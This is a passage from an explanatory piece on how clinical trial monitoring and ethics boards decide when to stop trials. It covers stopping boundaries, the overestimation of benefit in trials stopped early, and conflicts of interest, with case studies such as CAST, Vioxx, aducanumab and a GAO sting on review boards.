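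In the closed session, a non-voting independent statistician presents the results by group. There have been 128 deaths on the pill and 172 on placebo. The z-score is 2.54, just short of the O'Brien–Fleming boundary of 2.63. The difference of 44 deaths would have to be 46 to cross it. Serious kidney damage has occurred in 14 patients on the pill and nine on placebo.

One cardiologist wants to stop the trial, arguing that the evidence is already strong enough and that patients on placebo are dying while the board waits for two more deaths. The biostatistician replies that the boundary exists for results like this one, which look convincing but are a little weaker than everyone agreed to require. The two late hospitals may also have deaths to report, which could strengthen or weaken the result.

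The members ask the statistician for an unplanned analysis of how the result would change under different assumptions about the missing records. They also ask whether the patients with kidney damage had weak kidneys to begin with. The FDA's draft allows a board to request such extra analyses.

The board votes four to one to continue the trial. It also recommends kidney tests for all patients and a new warning in the consent form, and decides to meet again in three months instead of six. Because the trial uses a spending function, the statistician can calculate a valid threshold for the extra look at the data.

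The chair telephones the medical director and then sends a letter. The letter recommends continuing the trial with the kidney tests and the new warning, citing the published trial as the reason, and does not mention the deaths. The company may guess from the early meeting that something is close, but it cannot tell whether the news is good or bad. If the board had wanted no changes, one sentence from the FDA's draft would have been enough: "The DMC recommends that the trial continue as designed."

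The board keeps separate minutes for the open and closed sessions, and the closed-session minutes stay confidential until the trial ends. The company submits the proposed changes to the ethics board, which has to approve them, and to the FDA.

### When a board departs from its boundary

Even if the pill had led by 46 deaths that day, the board would still have had to discuss and vote. In the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, the z-score reached 2.82 at the sixth look, well above the stopping boundary of 2.23. The board still debated at length before it advised stopping. The trial had shown that propranolol helped for about three years, but it could not yet show whether patients should take it for five.

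A boundary usually covers one outcome in one trial, so it does not account for an unexpected side effect, a chance imbalance between the groups at the start, or a newly published result from another trial. Pocock wrote in 1978 that doctors could not be expected to accept a significance test as the only criterion for stopping. Futility rules leave even more to judgment. A board might let a futile trial finish because enrolment is complete and the remaining cost is small, or because doctors already use the treatment and need convincing that it does not work.

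The consequences of departing from the boundary depend on the direction. If the board stops for benefit at 44 deaths when the rule was 46, the false positive rate is no longer the one in the protocol. Nobody can calculate the new rate, because nobody knows what other results the board would have accepted. Regulators and doctors may reasonably trust the result less.

If the board continues the trial after the pill has crossed the boundary, the false positive rate does not rise, but participants on placebo are likely to keep dying at a higher rate than those on the pill. If the first 300 deaths included 46 more on placebo than on the pill, one would expect about 15 more on placebo among the next 100.

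Ignoring a futility boundary can push the false positive rate above the planned level only if the trial's designers lowered the threshold for success on the assumption that the board would always stop at the boundary. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues advise against designing trials this way.

Ellenberg argues that if board members ignore their boundary merely because they doubt that the benefit is as large as it looks, they should have asked for a stricter boundary at the start. That seems right, because the O'Brien–Fleming boundary already allows for early results that look too good, and members who discount such a result again are counting the same doubt twice. A new safety concern is different, since no one could have built it into the rule.

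Readers of the final paper can judge a decision to stop a trial only if they know the stopping rule. Under *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guideline for reporting randomised trials, researchers should explain any interim analyses and stopping guidelines.

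## Do monitoring boards stop trials at the right time?

Most trials that end early do so for reasons other than the data they collected. *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database* looked at 7,646 trials that had posted results on the American registry by February 2013. Of these, 905 (12%) had enrolled patients and then stopped early. Such reasons ended 68% of the 905, including 39% that stopped because of slow recruitment.

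Stopping because a treatment works is much rarer. *Randomized Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (Montori, Devereaux and colleagues, 2005) found 143 such trials in the medical literature. They made up 0.5% of randomised trials in leading journals in the early 1990s and 1.2% in 2000–2004. Both counts are old, and the registry figure leaves out trials that never posted results. Sponsors may well have abandoned many of those.

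### Two trials that stopped for harm

Heart attack survivors often have extra heartbeats that start in the damaged lower chambers of the heart, and those with many are more likely to die suddenly. To suppress the extra beats, doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs such as flecainide, which the FDA had approved in 1985 for a more serious rhythm disorder. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that safety data from the early 1980s had already linked the drug to dangerous heart rhythms, particularly in people with heart disease.

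The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987 to test whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives. Its organisers thought harm so unlikely that they planned to test only for benefit. The monitoring board had them add a boundary for harm before it saw any results. It first reviewed the deaths in September 1988, found few, and let the trial continue.

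In April 1989 the board found a clear excess of deaths on flecainide and a similar drug, encainide, and advised stopping both. The institute did so within days. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 755 patients had been taking one of the two drugs and 743 a placebo, for an average of ten months. In the final count, 63 had died on the drugs and 26 on placebo. By the rough formula used for the heart failure trial, the z-score is −3.9, far beyond what chance would produce. CAST had randomised only patients whose extra beats had responded to a drug in a trial run, so the drugs increased deaths even though they controlled the extra beats as doctors wanted. A later stage of the trial tested a third drug, moricizine, and also ended early because of deaths.

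Pfizer's torcetrapib was a new drug that raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol. The company tested it in a trial called ILLUMINATE, which enrolled 15,067 people with heart disease or diabetes, and planned to follow them for about four and a half years (*Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*). The drug seemed to work, raising HDL by 72% and lowering LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, by nearly 25% (*Unravelling HDL*).

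On 2 December 2006, the monitoring board told Pfizer that 82 patients on torcetrapib had died, against 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer ended the trial that day and gave up a drug it had spent about $800 million on. Two days earlier, its chief executive had told investors that torcetrapib would be one of the most important drugs of its generation. The final count was 93 deaths against 59, and *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* reports that heart attacks, strokes and similar events were also 1.2 percentage points more common on the drug.

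The deaths that the ILLUMINATE board reported give a z-score of about −2.7, much weaker evidence than in CAST. It was probably enough to justify stopping the trial, because torcetrapib, unlike the drugs in CAST, was not yet in use outside trials. An earlier sign of possible harm was that torcetrapib raised blood pressure, by 2.8 points in one smaller trial that *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* describes. But no one could tell from blood pressure and cholesterol readings whether the drug would cause more deaths than it prevented, so the board had to wait for deaths in the trial.

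### Why trials that stop for benefit look too good

Suppose the pill in the heart failure trial really cuts deaths by 23%. After 200 deaths, we would expect about 87 on the pill and 113 on placebo. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary allows the trial to stop at this point only if there are at least 46 fewer deaths on the pill, or 77 against 123. A trial that showed the true 23% cut would therefore continue, and one that stopped would show a cut of at least 37%.

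If this were the only interim look, about 8% of such trials would stop there, helped by chance, and would report an average cut of about 41%. The others would run to 500 deaths and report an average cut of about 22%, which is slightly too low because it excludes the trials with the best early results. *Randomised trials with provision for early stopping for benefit (or harm)* derives formulas for both the overestimate and the underestimate.

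Real trials often stop on far fewer events than this. In Montori and colleagues' collection, the typical trial stopped after 66 patients had the outcome that triggered the decision, and the treatment appeared to have nearly halved the risk, which few treatments do. Trials with fewer events reported larger effects, and no trial with more than 195 events reported that the treatment cut the risk by more than half. But Montori and colleagues did not compare these trials with trials that ran to the end, so they could not measure the exaggeration.

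In *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 matching trials that had not, covering 63 medical questions. Specialists decided which trials were similar enough to compare without seeing their results. On average, the relative risk (the risk with the treatment divided by the risk without it) in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the completed trials on the same question. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials taken together showed no significant benefit.

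The gap depended mostly on how many events a trial had recorded. The last column below shows each ratio applied to a treatment that cuts risk by 20% in the completed trials.

| Events when the trial stopped | Ratio of relative risks | Cut that the stopped trials would report |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | 0.37 | 70% |
| 200 to 500 | 0.65 | 48% |
| More than 500 | 0.88 | 30% |

After adjusting for the number of events, Bassler and colleagues found no significant difference between trials with and without a formal stopping rule. This makes sense because a stopping rule limits false positives but does not correct the size of the estimated benefit in trials that cross the boundary.

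### The statisticians' reply

Several statisticians wrote to the journal to object. *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (Berry, Carlin and Connor, 2010) compared the analysis to a trial in which researchers wait to see which patients do well and then assign them to the treatment group. Trials stop early because their results are good, so they naturally have better results than the rest.

In another letter, Goodman, Berry and Wittes argued that "bias" was the wrong word. They said that the results of trials with a stopping rule, taken together, are about right, because lucky trials that stop early balance the ones that continue. Pooling only the completed trials leaves out the best results and so underestimates the treatment's effect. They recommended averaging all the trials, including those that stopped early.

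In a secondary analysis, Bassler's team had also compared the stopped trials with the average of all trials, including the stopped ones. The ratio rose from 0.71 to 0.85, and the number of questions for which the average showed no significant benefit fell from 39 to 16. By this measure, stopped trials of a treatment that cuts risk by 20% would report a 32% reduction, rather than the 43% implied by the main analysis. This comparison has the opposite flaw, because each stopped trial is part of the average it is compared with. In their reply, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori added that an apparent success can discourage further trials, leaving few others to average it with.

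Korn, Freidlin and Mooney, of the US National Cancer Institute, questioned some of the matches between trials that reported early and completed trials. Two trials of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab had reported early that it roughly halved the rate of recurrence or death in women who had had surgery. The three completed trials they were compared with together showed a cut of only 20%. But two of those three studied women whose cancer had already spread. The third studied patients similar to those in the early reports and found an even larger benefit.

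The same three researchers had published a study in 2009 of 18 cancer trials run by the institute's research groups that had stopped or reported early because of good results. According to Vora and Bates (2026), in *Equipoise lost in pancreatic cancer*, its main finding was that in 17 of the 18, the effect at the final analysis was similar to the early one or only modestly smaller. This is reassuring, but the final analysis of a trial includes the patients whose results caused it to stop, so the two estimates partly rest on the same data. These trials also had the institute's statisticians behind them, whereas about a third of the trials in Montori's review either had no statistical stopping rule or did not report one. Guyatt, Bassler and Montori pointed out that the blood and cancer trials in their own data had a ratio of 0.75, close to that for all trials.

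Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials of drugs whose true effects they had set, which avoided the problem of choosing a comparison. In small trials typical of those in Montori's collection, the true benefit was about two-thirds of the reported one. In large trials modelled on a well-known study of blood pressure, the reported reduction in risk was too high by only about two percentage points. They concluded that a trial needs about 250 events to keep the overestimate below five percentage points, whether or not it stops early. Their results depend on a panel's guesses about how often new drugs work, and the overestimate grew when they assumed that fewer drugs work.

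The critics seem right that Bassler's 0.71 is too extreme, because of how the trials were sorted and because some were poorly matched. But the sorting doesn't explain most of the gap. In the heart failure example, removing the luckiest trials lowers the average of the rest only from 23% to 22%, while the stopped trials report 41%. The procedure may be accurate on average, but a doctor who reads one stopped trial sees only that trial's result.

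A benefit can be real even if its size is overestimated. The drug was harmful in fewer than 1% of the simulated trials that stopped for benefit. If a treatment prevents deaths and has few side effects, patients should take it whether it cuts the risk by 41% or by 23%. The size matters much more when the treatment is toxic or expensive, or when a good alternative exists, and a board should be slow to stop such a trial on 66 events. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming noted in their letter that statisticians have long had methods for correcting the overestimate, but only five of Montori's 143 trials reported a corrected figure for the benefit itself.

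Companies also have a motive to stop early. According to ecancer, a study of cancer trials found that 11 of 14 trials that had stopped for benefit and were published in 2005–2007 later supported an application to sell the drug. In one trial that Montori and colleagues reviewed, the organisers stopped for benefit even though the monitoring board had recommended continuing.

### A first look that came late

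Stopping rules can also make patients wait too long for an effective drug. The main trial of daraxonrasib, a pill for pancreatic cancer, enrolled 500 patients who had already had one treatment and randomly assigned them to the pill or more chemotherapy. The first interim analysis used data up to February 2026, 16 months after the trial opened and three months after the last patient joined. Median survival was 13.2 months on the pill and 6.7 months on chemotherapy. The FDA approved the drug on 26 August 2026.

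Patients on chemotherapy could not switch to the pill during the trial, and 38 of those assigned to chemotherapy never started it. Vora and Bates, who treat such patients, say one of their patients became discouraged after being assigned to chemotherapy and chose hospice care. They think an earlier look at the data might have got the pill to patients sooner. They contrast the trial with one of nivolumab for melanoma, in which an unplanned early look at the data favoured nivolumab and the board recommended offering it to the control group.

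There were reasons to wait. Several earlier drugs for pancreatic cancer had looked promising and then failed in large trials. Even in February the median patient had been in the trial for only 8.5 months, so Vora and Bates themselves treat the 13.2 months as provisional. Still, the difference was so large that an analysis after half as many deaths might well have crossed a strict stopping boundary. The delay came from the schedule, which the trial's designers had set before they knew how well the drug worked, rather than from any hesitation by the board after seeing the figures.

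### The Alzheimer's trials that stopped for futility

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen and Eisai tested it in two identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with about 1,640 patients with early disease. Patients received a high dose, a low dose or a placebo every month for 18 months. Doctors then scored their memory and ability to look after themselves on an 18-point scale.

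The plan included a futility analysis once about half of the patients had had time to finish. The trials would count as futile if conditional power (the chance of eventual success) was below 20% for both doses in both trials. The analysis used data up to 26 December 2018, and conditional power was below 20% in every case. The companies stopped both trials on 21 March 2019.

Patients had continued their visits during those three months. Biogen analysed the larger dataset and found that patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined 22% less than those on placebo, a statistically significant difference. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose had declined 2% more than those on placebo. In October 2019 Biogen announced that EMERGE had succeeded and that it would apply for approval.

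The statisticians wrongly assumed that the drug had the same effect in both trials. They pooled the results of EMERGE and ENGAGE and used the average to predict how the remaining patients in each trial would do. This is reasonable for identical trials, since it doubles the data. But by December the high dose was doing fairly well in EMERGE and badly in ENGAGE, and the average hid this. EMERGE would have passed the futility test on its own data. To see how pooling can change the result, suppose two trials are halfway through, with z-scores of 1.4 and −0.6. If the first trial's own trend continues, it has about a 51% chance of success. If its remaining patients get the average effect of the two trials, the chance falls to 17%, and the trial counts as futile.

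The analysis also assumed that later patients would respond like earlier ones. But in 2017 the companies had changed the protocol so that people with a gene variant that raises the risk of brain swelling could receive the full high dose, so patients who joined later got more of the drug. Biogen argued that this explained both the improvement in EMERGE and the failure of ENGAGE, where fewer patients had received the full dose for long enough. An FDA statistician who reviewed the data was not convinced.

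In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021, because it judged that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients, and required another trial to confirm the benefit. Three of the advisers resigned. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, restricted coverage to patients in trials, and few doctors prescribed the drug. In January 2024 Biogen abandoned it and ended the confirmatory trial.

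It is still unclear whether aducanumab works. The difference in EMERGE was only 0.39 points on the 18-point scale, and about a third of patients on the high dose had brain swelling on their scans. If both trials had run to the end, they might have shown a small benefit, or EMERGE's advantage might have faded. The board followed a rule that everyone had agreed on in advance, so the fault lay mainly in the rule. A safer rule would have required the board to judge each trial by its own results or assume the effect the companies had planned for, and to ask why two identical trials disagreed before stopping both.

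### Patients in the trial and patients after it

People in a trial would usually want it to stop as soon as one treatment is probably better, but future patients need to know how large the benefit is and whether side effects appear years later. Bassler and colleagues argue that boards also owe a duty to these future patients, who may number in the hundreds of thousands or millions. Mueller, Montori and colleagues, in *Ethical issues in stopping randomized trials early because of apparent benefit* (2007), recommend waiting for many outcome events and then continuing to recruit to see whether the trend lasts. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accept long follow-up where patients are in no serious danger, but think it would be wrong to keep assigning people to an inferior treatment for a life-threatening disease just to measure the benefit more precisely.

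The two groups' interests overlap more than this suggests. While a trial of a good drug continues, people outside it who have the same disease go without the drug too, and they far outnumber the participants. Both a delay and a misleading result can harm them. The delay is probably worse for a cancer that kills within a year, but if healthy people will take a pill for decades, a trial that stops after a few months could miss most of its important effects.

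A board's mistake is more likely to be noticed if it stops a trial too early than if it stops one too late. After an early stop, longer follow-up or another trial can contradict the result, and a company whose trial was stopped for futility has a strong incentive to re-examine the drug. A trial that runs too long usually produces a clear, convincing result, and the unnecessary deaths on the worse treatment appear in the final paper as part of the evidence that the other treatment is better. The patients' families and doctors did not see the interim results, and readers of the paper seldom do, so only an extreme case would stand out. Ellenberg imagines a trial that ends with 200 deaths in one group and five in the other, and says critics would rightly ask why it had not stopped long before.

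Wrongly stopping a trial for futility can be just as hard to detect. Data collection normally ends with the trial, so a drug that would have worked is abandoned before the evidence for it is complete. Biogen could reopen the question only because so many patients had finished treatment between the analysis and the announcement.

Researchers could measure some of the harm from late stopping by ordering the deaths in completed trials by date and working out when the results first crossed the planned stopping boundary. They could then count how many more patients died on the worse treatment after that date. They would need individual patients' records, which sponsors usually hold. They would also need the board's closed minutes to find out whether it had a good reason to continue.

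## How independent are the boards of those who pay for them?

The sponsor of a drug trial usually picks and pays the members of its monitoring board. An ethics board typically belongs to a university or hospital that earns money from research, or to a company that charges for its reviews. A member of a monitoring board who annoys the sponsor may not get another invitation, and a commercial ethics board that refuses too many studies may lose its clients. Regulators have allowed these payments but tried to control who serves on the boards and who sees the data.

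### Keeping the sponsor away from the results

The FDA's 2024 draft guidance advises against continuing financial ties to the sponsor's direct competitors as well as to the sponsor. In the heart failure trial, a cardiologist who advises the maker of a rival pill might gain if the trial's pill failed, and might want to stop the trial over a weak sign of harm.

Strong opinions, like money, can bias a board member. A professor who has argued for ten years that a type of drug saves lives may explain away the deaths of patients taking it. The FDA calls this an intellectual conflict of interest, and says that people known for strong views on a treatment are usually unsuitable for the board that monitors it.

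The charter limits the board as well as the company. Suppose that by the third meeting the pill has kept patients out of hospital but has not reduced deaths. If the members could make hospital stays the main outcome, they might turn a failing trial into a successful one, perhaps with good intentions. The FDA therefore wants the charter to bar the board from any role in redesigning the trial once members have seen unblinded data.

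The statistician who prepares the board's figures can cause a similar problem. Ellenberg imagines a trial that measures whether a drug improves heart failure. Another trial then reports that a related drug prolongs survival, and the sponsor considers making survival the main outcome of its own trial. If the trial's statistician takes part in that decision and already knows that patients on the drug are living longer, nobody can be sure the change was honest. Most company trials now use two statisticians, one who helps to run the trial and another who analyses the interim results and reports to the board. The second may know the trial less well, so some statisticians would rather have one person do both jobs and bring in a colleague only if the design has to change.

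If the company's medical director stayed for the closed session, members might soften their criticism of the pill, and the company would learn the results. Keeping the results from the company also leaves it free to respond to outside news. If another trial shows that a lower dose is safer, the company can lower its own dose without anyone suspecting that it was reacting to bad results in its own trial.

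These arrangements create a data firewall, in which the statistician gives unblinded results to the board and normally to no one else. Nearly all of them are recommended rather than legally required. They also cover only members' current ties, so a member who would like a consulting contract from the company next year has a reason to please it but nothing to disclose.

### When the best experts have ties

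The FDA warns that too rigid a definition of independence could exclude the most knowledgeable researchers, who have probably worked with the companies in their field. For a rare disease there may be only a dozen specialists, and the sponsor may have consulted all of them.

Companies stressed this problem in their comments on the FDA's draft guidance, according to *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees* (Hayes, 2024). PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association, asked for more flexibility because boards are multiplying and few people are qualified to serve on them. Samsung Bioepis, a South Korean drug company, argued that disclosing a conflict can be as important as avoiding it. But disclosure doesn't make a biased member less biased. It may be the best anyone can do for a rare disease, but a company testing a heart failure pill can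 choose from thousands of cardiologists.

PhRMA wanted looser separation in early trials too, because the company's team needs to see the data as it learns about the drug. The device makers' association AdvaMed and the drug company Regeneron objected to a passage that seemed to prevent boards from seeing whether a treatment works when they investigate certain side effects. Their objection was reasonable, since the FDA recommends elsewhere in the draft that boards weigh harm against benefit.

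The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation complained that the draft guidance had dropped the 2006 version's mention of patient representatives. Someone with cystic fibrosis may badly want a new drug to work, which looks like an intellectual conflict of interest. But they may also be better than a doctor at judging which side effects are worth enduring.

### Public funders are sponsors too

A government agency can have a stake in a trial it planned and paid for, even though it does not profit from the drug. In the Women's Health Initiative, staff of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute saw the interim results and took part in the board's discussions. According to Ellenberg, the institute would not let the board discuss its recommendations without staff present, and at times pressed the board to make a particular recommendation. Many outside experts rely on the National Institutes of Health for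 research grants, so they may be reluctant to keep arguing with its staff.

A 2009 paper about the institute's procedures said that when the institute disliked a board's advice, it worked with the board on a revised recommendation it would accept. The institute later allowed boards to hold sessions without its staff. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which had convened the board that corrected AstraZeneca's press release in 2021, went further and barred staff with a scientific role in a trial from monitoring it.

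### Vioxx and the chair's contract

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999. It hoped to show that the drug was gentler on the stomach than older painkillers such as naproxen. Merck's VIGOR trial compared the two drugs in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis.

By November 1999, 79 patients on Vioxx in the VIGOR trial had suffered serious heart problems or died, compared with 41 on naproxen. The difference gives a z-score of −3.5 by the rough formula used for the heart failure trial. That is stronger evidence of harm than the board in Pfizer's torcetrapib trial had when it recommended stopping. The VIGOR board voted to continue, and did so again at its last meeting in December, but asked Merck to analyse the heart problems as soon as possible.

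In 2006 National Public Radio (NPR) investigated what happened next, and the blog post *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest* (2006) quotes its report at length. Merck wanted to delay the analysis. When the board's chair, the Boston rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, insisted on it, Merck offered to count only the heart problems reported by a date one month before the trial ended, and he agreed. As a result, the published paper left out three of the 20 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx. In the data that Merck sent to the FDA in June 2000, the heart attack rates were 0.5% on Vioxx and 0.1% on naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases*.

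NPR also documented several ties between the board and the company:

- Weinblatt and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he became chair.
- Soon after agreeing to the cut-off date, he signed a contract to advise Merck for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day. Some patients were still taking their trial drugs.
- Another of the five members, David Bjorkman, told NPR that he had not spoken for Merck while on the board. He later found that he had given talks for its speakers' programme in the summer of 1999.
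- A Merck employee attended every meeting, including the private deliberations, and wrote the minutes.

Weinblatt replied that he had used his independent medical judgment throughout and that the board had finished its work before he signed the contract. A lawyer for Merck said the employee's presence had not stifled discussion. A 20-month review led by a former federal judge concluded that Merck's management had "acted with integrity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*. Merck's board of directors commissioned the review, which cost the company about $21 million.

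None of this proves that money changed anyone's vote. Weinblatt pressed Merck for an analysis that it wanted to delay, which a chair who was simply protecting the company would be unlikely to do. The board also had a scientific reason to hesitate. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the members could not tell whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them by making blood less likely to clot. But Curt Furberg, an expert on clinical trials, told NPR that there was no good evidence that naproxen had such an effect.

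The distinction should have mattered less to the board than it did. Under either explanation, patients on Vioxx were having more heart attacks than they would have had on naproxen, which any of their doctors could prescribe. They were also having about half as many serious stomach problems, but a heart attack is usually worse than a bleeding ulcer. Furberg and two other experts told NPR that, in retrospect, the board should have stopped the trial.

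Stopping in December would have spared few participants, because the trial ended within about three months. The greater harm was to people outside the trial. Vioxx was already on sale, and a clear warning in early 2000 could have reached many patients. The FDA did not add one to the label until April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it.

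A board like VIGOR's would go against several of the FDA's current recommendations. Under them, the company's employee should not attend closed sessions, and the chair should not own the company's stock. It is less clear whether they cover the chair's consulting contract, because he signed it after the board's last meeting. A ban on new contracts until the results are published would cover it.

The alternative to a compromised board may be no board at all. Merck also tested whether Vioxx could delay Alzheimer's disease in people with memory problems. It reported 29 deaths among patients taking Vioxx and 17 among those on placebo. When the FDA asked about safety in December 2001, the company disclosed that the trial had no monitoring board.

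### Contrave and the leaked results

In the LIGHT trial, the company itself breached confidentiality. Orexigen, a small Californian firm, wanted to sell a diet pill called Contrave, but the FDA first wanted evidence that it did not greatly increase heart attacks and strokes. LIGHT enrolled about 8,900 overweight people at higher risk of heart disease. Orexigen could apply for approval using an interim analysis, done after a quarter of the planned number of cardiovascular events, but was supposed to keep the figures confidential while the trial continued. The FDA approved Contrave in September 2014.

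On 3 March 2015 Orexigen published the interim figures in a filing to investors about a new patent. Patients on Contrave had had 35 heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, compared with 59 among patients on placebo. The company's share price jumped, because a diet pill that also protected the heart would have been very valuable.

The evidence was much weaker than it looked. The z-score was about 2.5, while an O'Brien–Fleming type boundary requires about 4.3 after a quarter of the events. The next 98 events favored placebo, with 55 on Contrave and 43 on placebo. At the halfway point, the totals were 90 on Contrave and 102 on placebo, and the risk on Contrave could have been anywhere from 43% lower to 34% higher.

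The trial's leaders ended it in May 2015. The FDA required a new trial, but that one stopped early too, so it remained unclear whether Contrave affects the heart.

The disclosure and the figures are documented, but the damage to the trial is partly inferred, because nobody has shown how many patients or doctors changed their behaviour after hearing the news. The leak also cannot have caused most of the reversal, since the trial ended only ten weeks later and most of the 98 events must have happened before the disclosure. The early result was probably due to chance. But if LIGHT had continued, patients on placebo would have had a reason to leave, and critics could have blamed the leak for any result they disliked.

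A monitoring board could not have prevented this. The FDA was willing to approve the drug on interim data, so somebody at the company had to see them despite the firewall. A regulator that accepts interim data could have an outside group prepare that part of the application and keep the figures from the company until the trial ends.

### Who should choose the members, and who should defend them?

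Some reformers want an independent public body to appoint monitoring boards. Ellenberg thinks this goes too far, because one organisation would struggle to find the right experts for every company trial. She suggests that the FDA could vet the names a company proposes, as it already vets its own advisers, though the agency would need more staff. A single ethics board for the whole trial could also vet the names, with the power to reject members who are too close to the sponsor.

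The FDA seems the better choice to judge whether a sponsor's advisers are independent. When Ellenberg wrote in 2012, few trials had a single ethics board. Many now do, but in company trials it is often a commercial board that the sponsor pays, so a contractor of the sponsor would be judging the sponsor's other advisers.

Monitoring board members also worry about being sued over a trial that went wrong. Ellenberg knows of colleagues whom lawyers have consulted in such cases, all of which ended in confidential settlements. Companies often agree to cover members' legal costs, but then the company's lawyers defend the member, and their first duty is to the company. If a family claimed that the heart failure trial should have stopped sooner, the company might want to blame the board, while the board might want to show that the company withheld data. Ellenberg would prefer members to buy their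 own insurance and add the cost to their fee, but insurers can hardly price the risk when the settlements are secret. Some institutes of the National Institutes of Health now provide cover through contractors.

In 2017 the biostatistician Thomas Fleming and colleagues also called for legal protection for members and for better training. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, a partnership founded by the FDA and Duke University, has recommended more training too. Training would help independence indirectly by giving sponsors more qualified people to choose from, which would leave them less excuse for appointing their own consultants.

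### The university's interest and the client's fee

A university's ethics board reviews the work of its members' colleagues, and the university may lose grants or company contracts if the board is slow or strict. Members are not allowed to vote on studies in which they have a conflict of interest, but some do. In a 2015 survey of board members at academic institutions, 25% of those who reported conflicts had voted on such a study, and 20% did not always disclose their conflicts, down from 45% in 2005.

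No federal rule requires boards to manage the conflicts of interest of the organisation that runs them, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). Most of the 11 boards the agency questioned had their own rules. Four of the five boards attached to institutions excluded people who raise research money. Five of the six commercial or other independent boards excluded staff from the business side. Some of these also barred members from owning shares in the company, or kept investors from seeing which studies were under review.

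Independent boards, which do not belong to any institution that conducts or sponsors research, date from 1968. They spread after 1981, when the FDA began requiring ethics approval for drug trials in private doctors' offices, which had no board of their own. Companies then began paying for more trials and wanted faster answers. The move towards a single board for each trial also helped them spread, since independent boards had more experience of working with many hospitals.

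GAO found that these boards' share of reviews of American drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, when they overtook university boards for the first time. The pandemic may have exaggerated the end of this rise by shutting down university research.

Private equity firms, which buy companies to sell them at a profit, have merged many of the independent boards. Two groups backed by such firms, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the independent boards' drug reviews in 2021, or roughly 44% of all reviews of American drug research. A drug company that dislikes one of them can threaten to move to the other, but neither is likely to close over one lost client. It is hard to say whether the mergers have made the boards more or less willing to refuse a study.

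### The device that did not exist

In 2008 and 2009, GAO tested the ethics review system with fake companies and forged documents. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress that investigators with no medical training had invented a surgical gel, a researcher and a medical licence. The investigators based the gel on a product that had been withdrawn from the market (*Trial safety lacking, says GAO*, The Scientist). They sent the study plan to three independent boards, chosen because they seemed to require little paperwork.

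Two boards rejected the gel study. A member of one called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board", and the manager of the other worried that the gel could cause deadly infections. The third, Coast IRB in Colorado, asked for a simpler consent form and then approved the study by seven votes to none, describing the gel in its minutes as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely claimed that the FDA had already cleared the gel for sale. Coast did not check the agency's public database, which listed no such clearance, or ask for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan.

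Coast's chief executive told Congress that the company had been the victim of an "elaborate scheme" and had suffered needless harm, according to Medical Device Daily (2009). The complaint is partly fair, because ethics boards are not set up to detect forged licences, and the two boards that rejected the plan had not questioned the licence either. But those two boards saw from the plan itself that it was dangerous. The FDA later found that Coast had broken several rules protecting research subjects, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. Coast agreed to stop reviewing new studies of FDA-regulated products, and later closed.

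The investigators also set up a fake ethics board with a mailbox as its office and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it plans for a new site in a study involving surgery, and five others inquired. The study was privately funded and did not involve an FDA-regulated product, so the fake board could have let it begin without registering with any agency. The investigators registered the board with HHS anyway. HHS then approved an application from the fake device company, which had named the fake board as its reviewer, after which the company could have applied for federal research money. Three HHS employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month. HHS later added a notice to its website that registration does not mean it has judged a board competent.

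Three boards are far too few to estimate how often commercial boards approve dangerous studies, and the investigators tested no university boards for comparison. Two of the three were willing to turn away a paying customer. But a company needs only one approval, so a real company refused by those two could still have run its study with Coast's approval.

### Few inspections

Fourteen years later, GAO found that the government still checked few boards. About 2,300 American boards were reviewing research under federal rules. The FDA inspected an average of 133 a year from 2010 to 2021. The Office for Human Research Protections averaged about seven inspections a year, covering fewer than 1% of the boards it oversaw. But its inspections are more thorough than the FDA's. Its staff look at 30 to 50 studies and watch the board meet, while FDA inspectors look at up to three.

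Neither agency had worked out how many inspections it needed or considered whether a board was commercial when choosing which to inspect. The FDA does give weight to the number of studies a board reviews, which should lead it to inspect the large commercial boards, but 47% of its inspections were of boards at hospitals and other health care organisations. University boards were involved in 88% of the other office's inspections. GAO recommended yearly risk assessments and some way of measuring whether boards protect people, and HHS agreed.

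The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023), who had requested the GAO inquiry with other senators, announced that private equity's takeover of ethics boards had worsened conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight. GAO's evidence was more mixed. Most of the 11 experts it interviewed worried that pursuing profit or speed might make these boards pay less attention to harm, but most also saw benefits. One said that boards with private equity money had well-trained, well-resourced staff. These are informed opinions, and GAO did not compare the boards' decisions.

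### Are commercial boards worse?

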